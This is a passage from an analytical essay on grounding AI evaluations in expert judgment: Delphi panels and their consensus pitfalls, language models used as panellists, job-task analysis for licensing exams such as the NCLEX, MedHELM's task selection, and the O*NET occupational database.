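A central criticism of Delphi is that agreement among its experts can mislead. Sackman regarded its results as manipulated group suggestion, not real consensus, and argued that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of lay people. He wanted to keep Delphi only as an informal exercise and otherwise replace it with rigorous questionnaires and controlled experiments. In *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He attributed consensus mainly to pressure to conform, conveyed to each member through the group statistics.

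Conformity also affects the measures that researchers use to declare consensus. In simulations by Birko and colleagues, experts' willingness to shift towards the group strongly affected seven of the nine measures. The interquartile range was one of the two exceptions.

The best evidence for Delphi comes from *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), a review of experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups did better than statistical groups, which pool individual answers without any exchange, in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. If feedback only made people conform, Delphi would be unlikely to beat simple pooling so often. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, so the evidence supports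 structured exchange in general more than Delphi in particular.

Such comparisons require questions with known answers. In 1968, for example, RAND ran ten experiments in which 14 groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions that could be checked in an almanac. How often pharmacists perform a task is also a factual question, so Rowe and Wright's defence plausibly applies to frequency ratings too. It is much less relevant to importance ratings, which partly express values.

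Experiments within working panels are less decisive. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared how two kinds of feedback affected drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement. They describe the results in their subtitle as "mixed messages".

### Agreement from chance, wording and drop-out

A panel can also reach consensus because of who happens to be on it, rather than because anyone was persuaded. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly divided 50 clinicians, scientists and patient representatives into two groups of 25. Both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. In the first round, before any feedback, one group reached the 75% consensus threshold on 20 statements and the other on 13. The groups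 came from the same pool and used the same rule, so the difference was most likely due to chance in who was assigned to each group. If the statements had been evaluation tasks, at least a quarter of them would have been kept or dropped depending on which group rated them.

People then revised the failed statements for one group, while an AI system drafted the revisions for the other. In the second round, the totals rose to 26 and 24. Neither group rated the failed statements again in their original form, so the study cannot show how much of the rise came from the new wording and how much from rating the statements a second time. One statement passed because 12 of 16 respondents agreed with it, which is exactly 75% of respondents but only 48% of the 25 people in the group.

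Rewording can raise agreement without improving the answers. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models score texts against written criteria. One of the five then rewrote the criteria that the group had applied most inconsistently. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the models rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On this scale, 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's standards for improvement. Human panellists may respond differently, but they too can come to share a reading of a question that isn't the most useful one.

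Drop-out can produce consensus even if nobody changes a rating. Suppose 14 of 20 panellists, or 70%, call a task essential, so it fails a 75% rule. If three of the six dissenters leave before the next round, the same 14 people make up 82% of the panel and the task passes. Losses of this size are common, since the median panel in Schifano and Niederberger's review shrank from 31 members to 26. Random departures would keep the share near 70% on average, so the result depends on who leaves. Organisers can check whether dissenters were more likely to leave by comparing the first-round ratings of members who left with the ratings of those who stayed.

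### Stable ratings and agreed ratings

Ratings are stable when they stop changing from one round to the next, and they agree when they are close together. Suppose six pharmacists rate replying to complaints as 2 out of 9, six rate it as 9, and nobody changes their rating in the next round. The ratings are stable, but the pharmacists disagree. Another round would probably only add pressure to conform. The split is informative because it may reflect two kinds of job or two views of what pharmacists should do.

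A panel can also reach agreement before its ratings are stable. If ratings of stock lists run from 3 to 9 in the second round and all fall on 7 or 8 in the third, the panel agrees, but the ratings have just moved a long way and nobody knows where they would settle. In a six-round experiment reported in *The Delphi Technique* (1986), groups reached stability only after the fourth round. That result may not hold for every panel, but most health studies hold two or three rounds, and few stop because the ratings have become stable. Some of the consensus they report may therefore reflect opinions that were still changing.

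### Contested, new and rare tasks

Even with a complete list and a well-run panel, someone must decide what to do with tasks that fail the consensus rule. Rare tasks are more likely to fail because few panellists know them. Suppose a fifth of hospital pharmacists prepare chemotherapy for children. A representative panel of 12 would include two or three of them. They might all rate the task 9, but a 75% rule requires high ratings from nine panellists, so the decision would rest with people who never do the task.

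In Jillson's study, such a filter removed 103 of the 128 factors that panellists had named. Jillson kept only the 25 that at least three people had linked to the same change in drug use. Many of the discarded factors may have been trivial, but a count of votes cannot distinguish a trivial factor from an important one that only one specialist knew about.

Panels may also struggle to agree on new tasks because their members have little shared experience of them. For example, few pharmacists may yet have checked a medicines list drafted by an AI system. In the study by Nello and colleagues, the statements that still failed after revision typically concerned contentious or speculative issues with little evidence. An evaluation may be most useful in these areas because other sources provide so little information about them.

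Removing the tasks that experts disagree about can change an AI system's score. Suppose a panel agrees on 40 tasks and is divided over 10 more, and a system succeeds on 90% of the agreed tasks and 50% of the contested ones. The system scores 90% on a test of only the agreed tasks, but 82% on a test that weights all 50 equally. Another system could do better on the contested tasks, and removing them would then lower its score. An evaluator who drops the contested tasks won't know how they would have changed the result.

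Defenders of Delphi can reply that the method does not require discarding dissent. When objectives polarised the panel, Jillson sent them back for another vote, and the study of intellectual disability described earlier published the items that failed its threshold. An evaluator could go further and put contested tasks in a separate stratum, a part of the test with its own items and score. The system in the example would then receive two results, 90% and 50%, and readers could decide how much weight to give each.

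Putting contested tasks in a separate stratum is a good way to avoid discarding them, provided that organisers distinguish them from tasks that nearly everyone rates as unimportant, which also fail the consensus rule but can usually be dropped. Tasks with widely spread ratings belong in the contested stratum, as do those that only a few specialists know but rate highly. Some of them may need several acceptable answers, or a description of what the system did instead of a mark. However, a separate stratum cannot recover tasks that nobody put on the list, and it does not show whether experts reached agreement on the other tasks through reasoning or conformity.

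### Language models as panellists

Language models allow an unusually clear test of how much weight agreement deserves, because a researcher can build a panel from a single model. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology by 2030. In 2024 they put the questions to three models at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Each "panel" was five separate answers from the same model, with no feedback between them. As in the original study, an interquartile range of 1 or less counted as consensus.

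| Panel | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 150 (83.3%) | 154 (85.6%) | 151 (83.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 179 (99.4%) | 172 (95.6%) | 168 (93.3%) |
| Llama 3 | 180 (100%) | 161 (89.4%) | 162 (90.0%) |

The human experts had reached consensus on 141 questions (78.3%), fewer than any of the nine panels of models. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so five answers are close to one opinion counted five times. In the formula for independent judges, ρ is then close to 1 and so is n_eff. At that setting, every panel reached consensus on every question for which the researchers could calculate its spread. In the missing cases, including all 30 for GPT-3.5, the model had not given usable ratings. GPT-4o and Llama 3 reached consensus on all 39 questions that had divided the human experts.

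Agreement supports an answer only to the extent that a panel agrees more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Llama 3's answers at temperature 0 agreed on every question, so they would have agreed whether they were right or wrong, and their consensus is no evidence about which answers are correct. They also differed significantly from the human experts' answers on 46.1% of the questions. Agreement among human experts is better evidence if they have different knowledge and sometimes disagree when they are mistaken, but the percentage agreement that a consensus rule requires does not show how much better.

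The models also differed from each other, even though each model's own answers agreed closely. Llama 3 at temperature 0 gave a higher median rating than the humans on 48.9% of the questions, while GPT-4o at temperature 1.0 gave a lower one on 42.2%. Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that agreement among a model's answers reflects internal consistency and does not make the answers more valid. They also acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data. They report that the models' ratings were closer to the experts' at higher temperatures, but this may be partly a statistical effect, since a difference is harder to detect when five answers are more spread out.

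Panels of models can nevertheless make accurate estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave models the roles of different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked the panels to predict how often an AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The predictions also depended on relevant evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, performance fell sharply, and the correlation became negative on two benchmarks.

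These results are a reason not to dismiss models as panellists, but they still give no reason to infer correctness from agreement. Each prediction was the average of a single round, so convergence cannot explain its accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz could also check each prediction against a known number, which is not possible for a judgment about which tasks matter.

Lorenz and Fritz studied convergence by having models redo a human panel's estimates of ransomware risk. Before feedback, different specialist roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, and feedback reduced this to 0.5 points. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and still by 4.4 afterwards. An organiser who used only one model would have seen almost complete agreement and missed most of the remaining uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz therefore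 recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models, not the final spread.

Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, used one model as both the organiser and the experts. They considered the bandwagon effect negligible because the simulated experts did not differ in strength of personality. But the sharp convergence that Lorenz and Fritz measured suggests that a panel can lose its diversity without strong personalities. Bertolotti and Mari also wrote the opening questions themselves and acknowledged that the method is sensitive to its starting conditions, so replacing the experts with a model does not remove the influence of the first list.

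Simulated experts can also share a misunderstanding. One ransomware question was about the size of a ransom payment, and the briefing gave both the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount paid ($550,000). In each of two panels built from different models, four of the five simulated experts started by multiplying the two figures, although the question was meant to cover only cases where the victim pays. Clearer wording brought the estimates much closer to the human panel's. Lorenz and Fritz could trace the error because they had the models' reasoning and a human panel for comparison.

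Using several models reduces dependence on any one of them, but their agreement can still be mistaken. A panel of the three models that İyigün and colleagues tested would have unanimously approved 31 items that most of the spine surgeons had not supported.

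## Job-task analysis, from practitioner survey to test plan

In a job-task analysis, practitioners rate how often they perform each task and how much it matters, and analysts average the ratings. The analysts use the averages to write a test plan, which sets each content area's share of the test. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, the practitioners don't have to agree, because a task can receive a weight even if its ratings differ widely.

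The main users of job-task analysis are organisations that license or certify professionals, many of which call it practice analysis. A licence is a government's permission to work in an occupation, while certification is usually voluntary and often marks a more advanced level. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe both as ways to protect the public by ensuring that practitioners are at least minimally competent.

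A licensing exam is meant to protect the public, so it covers less than the whole job. Knapp and Knapp (1995) explain in *Practice Analysis* that it should cover only duties and knowledge that are crucial to protecting the public, at the level of someone entering the profession. It should leave out skills that help a person succeed at work but don't affect public safety. An AI benchmark that copies a licensing exam has the same narrow scope, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the AI can do the work of experienced staff.

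### How nurses' work becomes an exam

New registered nurses in the United States take the NCLEX-RN, an exam run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). NCSBN normally repeats its job-task analysis every three years, and its *2024 RN Practice Analysis* (2025) describes the most recent one.

NCSBN began with a panel of ten nurses, who were either newly licensed or worked with nurses in their first year. It asked each panellist to obtain activity logs from at least four new nurses, along with job descriptions and evaluation forms from their workplace. The panel also had lists from earlier surveys and a summary of interviews with nursing leaders. It used this material to write 149 activity statements, trying to keep them equally specific and to avoid overlap. The panel arranged the statements under the headings of the existing test plan, which is convenient but makes it easier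 to overlook work that fits none of them.

NCSBN then emailed a survey to 23,747 people chosen at random from those who had recently passed the exam. It divided the 149 activities among six versions of the survey, so each nurse rated only 24 or 25. For each activity, nurses reported whether it applied to their workplace and how often they performed it, from 0 to "5 times or more". They also rated its importance for patient safety from 1 to 5 and its relevance to clinical judgment from 1 to 4. After removing undeliverable surveys and ineligible respondents, NCSBN had 3,897 usable replies (a 16.5% response rate), or roughly 650 for each activity.

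NCSBN calculated two averages for each rating, one for nurses in workplaces where the activity applies and one for all respondents. The lowest average frequency was 1.96 among nurses in relevant workplaces, but 0.59 among all respondents. A test plan based on the average for all respondents would give specialised activities much less weight.

NCSBN also reviews the test plan every three years. According to *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan*, it analyses the survey data to determine whether the plan needs to change.

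Other programmes write the first list differently. Knapp and Knapp describe DACUM (short for "develop a curriculum"), in which 8 to 12 experts brainstorm with a facilitator who has never worked in the profession. They typically produce 50 to 200 tasks. In the critical incident technique, practitioners and supervisors describe occasions when someone did the job especially well or badly. Analysts usually need hundreds of these accounts and may still miss parts of the job, so Knapp and Knapp suggest using them to supplement a list from another source. For an AI evaluation, such accounts would be a good source of difficult test items, but they would not reliably show how often the difficulties arise.

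### What American standards require

American guidelines call for licensing and hiring tests to be based on a job-task analysis but don't prescribe a method. The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) allow any method that suits the kind of validity an employer wants to show. Knapp and Knapp explain that, for content validity, the analysis must focus on observable behaviour, tasks and work products, not on personality. The Uniform Guidelines cover hiring, but they and the court cases based on them have also influenced licensing.

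Knapp and Knapp cite a review of court cases from 1982 onwards that identified three further requirements:

- People who do the job should take part in the analysis.
- They should represent the different regions and settings in which people do the job.
- The test's developers must show a link between the tasks in the analysis and the content of the test.

The last requirement means that a careful survey cannot rescue a test whose items ignore the results.

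The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, quoted in *Advancing Alignment Arguments in Supporting Scoring Interpretation and Use Claims* (Abrams, Reynolds and O'Leary, 2020), calls for "a close link between test content and the job". The National Commission for Certifying Agencies, which accredits certification programmes, requires them to base the weight of each exam section on a job analysis.

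There is less agreement on how to carry out the analysis. Mark Raymond's *Job Analysis and the Specification of Content for Licensure and Certification Examinations* (2001) drew attention to the lack of agreed methods. *Review of methods to identify the critical job-tasks*, which concerns the emergency services, also reports that there are no published guidelines and that no single method suits every purpose. *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations* gives five years as the longest acceptable gap between analyses, while NCSBN usually repeats its analysis every three. Either gap may suit a profession that changes slowly, but the tasks people give to AI systems can change within months.

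These rules were written for tests that affect people's careers and do not bind AI benchmark developers. They are still a useful standard of comparison, particularly the requirements to involve people who do the job and to justify the weights.

### Turning ratings into exam shares

Suppose nurses have rated four tasks from 1 to 5 for frequency and for importance. If task i has frequency fᵢ and importance mᵢ, its weight is fᵢ + mᵢ under an additive rule and fᵢ × mᵢ under a multiplicative one. Its share of the exam is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

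| Task | Frequency | Importance | Share by adding | Share by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give scheduled medicines | 5 | 5 | 10/31 = 32% | 25/57 = 44% |
| Record vital signs | 5 | 3 | 8/31 = 26% | 15/57 = 26% |
| Teach a patient before discharge | 3 | 4 | 7/31 = 23% | 12/57 = 21% |
| Respond to a cardiac arrest | 1 | 5 | 6/31 = 19% | 5/57 = 9% |

In an exam of 100 questions, the additive rule gives cardiac arrest 19 questions and the multiplicative rule gives it 9. Multiplying gives less weight to a task rated low on either scale. A task rated 1 and 5 has the same sum as one rated 3 and 3, but a smaller product (5 compared with 9).

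Kane, Kingsbury and colleagues (1989) proposed a multiplicative model in *Combining Data on Criticality and Frequency in Developing Test Plans for Licensure and Certification Examinations*. There is a good argument for multiplying if the numbers are real quantities. Multiplying the number of times nurses perform a task by the harm that one failure would cause shows how much harm is at stake in that task, which adding them would not.

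But a task rated 5 for frequency does not happen exactly five times as often as one rated 1, and the multiplicative rule's results depend on where the scale starts. If the nurses had used a frequency scale of 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, each frequency in the table would be one lower. The products would become 20, 12, 8 and 0, and cardiac arrest would be dropped from the exam, whereas under the additive rule it would still receive 19%.

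The additive rule depends instead on the lengths of the scales. *Practice analysis of junior doctors in Ethiopia* describes an exam plan based partly on the sum of mean frequency (1 to 5) and mean importance (1 to 3). Frequency can change this sum by up to four points and importance by only two, so frequency has more influence, though nobody explicitly chose that. The researchers then averaged the sums within each subject, such as surgery or paediatrics, and converted the averages into proportions. Because every average lies between 2 and 8, this step could not give one subject more than four times the share of another, however much their workloads differed.

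Test developers can instead ask people directly what percentage of the questions each category should receive. Raymond (1996), in *Establishing Weights for Test Plans for Licensure and Certification Examinations*, evaluated two methods, one of which had a panel of experts state these percentages. In the survey described in *Leadership tasks in public health*, respondents rated 103 tasks for frequency and importance and also stated what percentage of the exam each of ten domains should receive. The analysts averaged the frequency and importance ratings with equal weight. Asking for percentages has the advantage of forcing respondents to choose, because giving more to one domain means giving less to another.

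In an AI evaluation, the rule can change the overall score. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of the items about medicines, 95% of those about vital signs, 90% of those about teaching and 40% of those about cardiac arrest. It scores 83% with the additive weights and 89% with the multiplicative ones. If frequency is rated from 0 to 4, the multiplicative score is 94%, because cardiac arrest has a frequency rating of 0 and therefore gets no weight. Evaluators can show this dependence by publishing the frequency and importance ratings separately and reporting the score under more than one rule.

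### Errors in practitioners' ratings

A weighting rule needs reliable ratings. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (Dierdorff and Wilson, 2003) combined 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Raters agreed more about specific tasks than about broad work activities, and ratings of frequency and importance were more reliable than ratings of difficulty or time spent. Job-holders gave less reliable ratings than professional analysts or technical experts, yet courts expect job-holders to take part in the analysis.

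A large sample solves much of this problem. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's ratings:

R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If r is only 0.2, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of 0.71, and the average of 650 ratings, roughly the number each nursing activity received, has a reliability above 0.99. As with Delphi panels, however, a larger sample does not remove errors that respondents share.

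Morgeson and Campion (1997), in *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis*, identified 16 influences that could produce shared errors. Some are social, such as pressure to conform and the wish to make a good impression. Others are cognitive, such as carelessness, information overload and halo effects, in which a general impression of the job affects the rating of each task. The paper does not establish how often these influences distort ratings.

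Respondents to the nursing survey may have inflated their importance ratings. Among nurses in relevant workplaces, average importance ranged only from 3.89 to 4.93 out of 5, and nurses rated most activities as more important than the expert panel did. However, the panel's ratings are not necessarily correct, and high ratings are partly to be expected because the panel had already checked that each activity related to safe care. Either way, the importance ratings do little to distinguish activities. The highest average importance is only 1.27 times the lowest, while the highest average frequency is 2.5 times the lowest, so frequency would largely determine the weights if someone multiplied the two.

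In another survey, importance ratings removed no tasks. *Advancing a new evidence-based professional in health care*, on the certification of health and wellness coaches, puts the usual minimum mean importance for keeping a task between 2.0 (lenient) and 3.0 (strict). Every task exceeded 3.0. The ratings don't show whether the panel had drafted an excellent list or respondents were reluctant to call part of their own job unimportant.

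NCSBN reports a reliability of 0.92 for its survey, but this figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency and does not show that nurses agreed on which activities matter most. Alpha is high when people who rate one activity above average also tend to rate the others above average, so it would rise if some nurses rated everything high and others rated everything low.

Low response is another weakness. About five in six nurses who received NCSBN's survey are missing from its results. The respondents resembled the population fairly closely by state, but the busiest nurses may have been the least likely to reply. The public-health survey used a convenience sample and asked recipients to forward the link, so it has no meaningful response rate.

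These problems have partial remedies. NCSBN's six short versions of the survey reduce the burden on each nurse, and its activity logs make the first list of activities less dependent on memory. NCSBN also sent a survey to people who had not replied the first time. Those who answered gave importance ratings similar to the original respondents', though the frequencies they reported differed for a few activities. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since we don't know how people who ignored both surveys would have answered.

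Records of actual work can replace self-reported frequency altogether. O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues, in *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, checked the American certification exam for family doctors against a 2012 national survey of visits to doctors. The survey showed how often family doctors encountered each diagnosis, and a panel of experts rated how critical it was to diagnose and treat the condition correctly. This approach is sensible because the experts judge only what the records cannot show.

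### How MedHELM chose its 121 tasks

MedHELM is a collection of benchmarks that researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and elsewhere built to test language models on medical work. They wanted to move beyond medical exam questions, on which models already scored about 99%, and they consulted clinicians about which tasks to cover. MedHELM is therefore a good case for seeing how much of a job-task analysis carries over to AI evaluation in practice.

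Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) took their first tasks from a review of published studies that had tested language models in health care. With one clinician, they reorganised these into 98 tasks in 21 subcategories and five categories: clinical decision support, clinical documentation, patient communication, medical research, and administration. They therefore started from what researchers had already tested rather than from a record of what clinicians do. About 64% of the studies in the review had focused on licensing exams and diagnosis.

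The team then surveyed 29 clinicians from 14 medical specialties, 26 of them at Stanford. The survey took about half an hour and had two parts. In one, the clinicians assigned each subcategory to one of the five categories, and 96.7% of their answers matched the team's arrangement. If everyone sorted all 21 subcategories, that is about 20 mismatches in 609 decisions. Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the scheme reflects how health professionals think about their work. The result suggests that the category names are clear, but it is not difficult to assign "scheduling resources and staff" to "administration and workflow". The figure does not measure agreement on the definitions of tasks, and it is not evidence that the list is complete.

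In the other part, clinicians rated how comprehensive the list was, from 1 (very few routine medical tasks) to 5 (all of them). The average rating was 4.21. The team used the clinicians' 107 comments, some of which suggested missing tasks, to revise the list. The final version had 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, a net increase of 23 tasks.

The rating of 4.21 applies to the draft, and the paper does not report asking clinicians to rate the final list. The final list is probably more complete, though some of the 23 additional tasks may have come from splitting old ones. But clinicians rated the draft highly even though it needed so much expansion, so a high rating is weak evidence that little is missing. People find it hard to notice what a list leaves out. The surgeons, for example, omitted many steps of procedures they were teaching.

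| | Nursing exam (2024) | MedHELM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of first list | Activity logs, job descriptions, earlier lists, interviews and ten nurses | Published tests of language models, reorganised with one clinician |
| Tasks in the survey | 149 | 98 |
| Respondents | 3,897 new nurses from a national random sample | 29 clinicians, 26 of them at Stanford |
| Frequency ratings | Yes | No |
| Importance ratings | Yes | No |
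| Rating of the list's completeness | None reported | 4.21 out of 5 |

The most important difference is that MedHELM's clinicians never rated how often a task arises or how much it matters. Without those ratings, the authors could not calculate weights or write a test plan in the usual sense. The survey also included only clinicians, although MedHELM lists administrators and billing specialists as performing the administrative tasks, and researchers and epidemiologists as performing the research tasks. The courts' requirement to involve people who do the job would count against the administrative and research tasks on the list.

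MedHELM weights its task categories implicitly, because its overall average counts every benchmark equally. In the published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 12 of the 37 benchmarks test clinical decision support, so that category makes up 32% of the average. Administration has five benchmarks and makes up 14%. In the earlier version, decision support had ten of the 35 benchmarks and made up 29%. Adding MedQA and MedMCQA, both sets of exam-style questions, increased its weight without any new evidence about clinicians' work.

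The claim that MedHELM covers its whole field also depends on the level at which coverage is measured. Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, so coverage at that level is 100%. If each of the 37 benchmarks addressed one different task, they would cover 31% of the 121 tasks. The true share could be higher or lower, because some benchmarks may address several tasks and others may overlap. Abrams and colleagues describe a method for checking school tests in which at least half of the learning objectives should have a matching item, and less than 41% counts as a failure. To meet the 50% standard, MedHELM's benchmarks would have to address at least 61 different tasks.

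A subcategory can count as covered even if the benchmarks don't test all of its tasks. The tasks under "scheduling resources and staff" include scheduling staff and managing inventory, equipment and facilities. Of the five administrative benchmarks, three concern referrals, one billing codes and one questions about clinical documentation. None of their descriptions mentions staff schedules or supplies.

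MedHELM is still a clear improvement on choosing whatever datasets are available. It published its full list of tasks, asked practitioners what was missing and created 13 new benchmarks, most of them from real patient records. A larger survey could supply much of what it lacks by asking doctors, nurses, administrators and researchers to rate the frequency and importance of the tasks they perform. The list could be divided among several short questionnaires, as in the nursing survey.

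### Whether a small sample of tasks is enough for a model

Even with a perfect test plan, an exam covers only a small sample of a profession's tasks. This works reasonably well for people because they learn related skills together, so someone who has mastered the tasks in the exam has usually mastered most of the others. Credentialing bodies also typically require education and experience, as Margolis and colleagues note, although many certifications do not.

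A language model has no supervised year on a ward to fill the gaps in an exam. It may also perform very well on one task and badly on another that a person would find no harder. The consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator draws k tasks at random from a long list and measures a system's success on each one accurately. If its success rates across all the tasks have a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of its estimated average is:

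SE = τ / √k

A nurse and a model might both succeed 80% of the time on average, but with a standard deviation between tasks of 5 percentage points for the nurse and 30 for the model. If the test covers four tasks, the standard error of the average is 2.5 points for the nurse and 15 for the model. The evaluator would need 144 tasks to estimate the model's average as precisely as four tasks estimate the nurse's. Adding more items on the same four tasks would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the tasks that the test leaves out.

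MedHELM offers some evidence of how unevenly real models perform across tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, o3-mini averaged 0.85 on writing clinical notes but 0.61 on administration. All nine models did worse on administration than on notes. However, a jury of three language models scored all the benchmarks on notes, while the administrative ones required a match with fixed answers or codes, so some of the gap may reflect the scoring method.

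Changes in rank are more informative because the same marking method applies to every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general benchmarks to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th, but DeepSeek R1 stayed near the top on both. With only nine models, each place in the ranking spans more than ten percentile points, so these falls are only a few places each. General ability evidently carries over partly to medical tasks, but not reliably enough to replace testing them.

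The contrast between near-perfect exam results and lower scores on MedHELM is weaker evidence than it first appears. Models did badly at assigning billing codes and writing database queries, but a medical licence does not certify that a doctor can do those things either. Their poor results at calculating medical values from patients' notes are more relevant, since a doctor may need to do this in ordinary practice. All nine models also date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Newer models may perform more evenly across tasks or have different gaps.

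The thin-sampling inference may still hold for some fields and models. Evaluators could test it by predicting a model's results on held-out tasks from its results on the others. If the predictions were accurate across many models, a short test would be justified. Until someone has shown this for a given field, evaluators should spread a fixed number of items over more tasks and report how much success varies between tasks.

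An evaluation should include the most dangerous tasks even if its predictions would be accurate on average without them. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of a job's tasks and always fails on the other 5%. A random sample of 20 tasks would include none of the failures about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If one of those failures could kill a patient, the evaluator should test that task directly, even if it is too rare to get much weight in the exam.

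## Occupational task databases as the source of an evaluation

A job-task analysis needs a large survey for each occupation, so an AI developer could hardly run one for every job that an AI system might do. The US federal government already collects much of the same information in O\*NET, a free, downloadable database that describes more than 900 occupations, lists their tasks and includes ratings of those tasks. AI researchers use it to choose occupations, label test items and support claims about how much of the economy a test covers.

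The Department of Labor sponsors O\*NET mainly to help people choose careers and to help employers, colleges and public agencies plan training. A task list that gives a school-leaver a fair idea of what accountants do may still be a poor basis for testing an AI system on accountancy.

### How O\*NET is compiled

A task statement is one sentence about something that people in an occupation do. One statement for legal secretaries is "Prepare and distribute invoices to bill clients or pay account expenses". O\*NET's *Task Statements* file had 18,838 statements in August 2026, an average of about 20 per occupation.

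The National Center for O\*NET Development refines the task statements with feedback from experts at professional associations. People who know the occupation then rate the finished list, so a task missing from it gets no rating, as in a Delphi study with a ready-made list.

The Department of Labor (2024) described the raters in a filing seeking permission to continue the survey behind O\*NET. For about 75% of occupations, the ratings came from workers. The survey's contractor draws a random sample from a list of 18 million workplaces, then samples the people there who do the job. For the other 25%, where such workers are hard to reach, it surveys experts, usually found through professional associations. An expert needs at least one year's work in the occupation, five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some contact with the job in the past six months.

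Respondents judge whether each task is relevant to the job, how often people do it and how important it is. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of respondents judge it relevant and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0 out of 5. All other tasks are "supplemental".

The samples are much smaller than the one for the American nursing exam, where about 650 nurses rated each activity. An occupation is ready for publication once 15 usable copies of each of three questionnaires have come back. Each worker fills in only one questionnaire, but all three contain the task questions, so at least 45 workers rate the tasks. Experts fill in all three, so if the same minimum applies to them, the ratings could come from as few as 15 experts.

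According to O\*NET's statistical filing, when 15 to 25 people answer a five-point question, the 95% confidence interval typically extends 0.6 points on either side of the mean. With 45 people, it would extend roughly 0.4 points, if opinions about tasks vary as much as opinions about other matters. A task with a mean importance of 3.2 could therefore easily be on the wrong side of the line between core and supplemental tasks.

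The survey can also leave out many workplaces. To save effort, the contractor looks for each occupation only in the industries and sizes of business where it is most common, which may together employ as little as half of its workers. The survey team tested the effect on 18 occupations with at least 80% coverage. It cut the data down to 50% coverage, recalculated the averages and found no systematic difference. This is good evidence that the omissions don't distort the ratings, but weaker evidence that the task list is complete, because the recalculation could not reveal an unlisted task that people do only in the omitted workplaces.

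Response rates are falling among both employers and workers. The department has therefore enlarged the samples and relied more on experts, who may supply the data for 40% of occupations by February 2027. This keeps the database going, but more of the judgments come from members of professional associations instead of a random sample of workers, and some of those members train or supervise others rather than do the job.

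Analysts link the task statements to three levels of work activity, which are broader categories that many occupations share. The counts below come from release 31.0 of O\*NET, and the last column assumes that each statement belongs to only one category at each level.

| Level | Number | Average number of task statements in each |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 18,838 | 1 |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | 9 |
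| Intermediate work activity | 332 | 57 |
| General work activity | 41 | 459 |

Researchers need these shared categories to compare occupations, and some also use them to classify people's conversations with AI systems. But a test can count as covering a category of 459 tasks even if it has only one item in that category.

### How old the ratings are

A schedule in O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows that about 100 occupations a year have received new data from workers or experts since 2003. At that rate, updating all 912 occupations that now have such data would take about nine years. The pace has recently been uneven. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new task ratings for 78 occupations in release 30.0, while O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new ratings for 205 in August 2026.

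These figures limit how recent the ratings can be. The main yearly releases from 2019 to 2026 contained at most 833 sets of new task ratings. Even if no occupation received more than one set, at least 79 of the 912 occupations must still have ratings from 2018 or earlier, and at most 453, about half, can have ratings published since 2023. The ratings are probably older than these limits suggest, because some occupations were updated more than once. The file of task statements gives a date for each entry, so an evaluator can check the age of the relevant ones.

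Old ratings are a particular problem for AI evaluation because evaluators are often most interested in the work that is changing fastest. To keep the database current, the department publishes updates every year, gives priority to new and fast-growing occupations, and collects "emerging tasks", which are new or revised statements proposed for future surveys. Release 31.0 had 338 of these, compared with 18,838 established statements. The program has also begun to use AI, with advice from experts, to find emerging tasks, and in release 29.3 O\*NET added ones related to drones to 55 occupations this way. An evaluator who uses only the rated statements will miss such tasks until a survey includes them.

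### Uneven statements and a single country

The best-known outside review of O\*NET is the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010). Its history of the system shows that much of O\*NET was designed to describe jobs for people choosing between them. In a pilot, for example, workers rated how well each of 21 values described their occupation. These ratings can help someone find satisfying work, but they do not help an evaluator decide what to put in a test.

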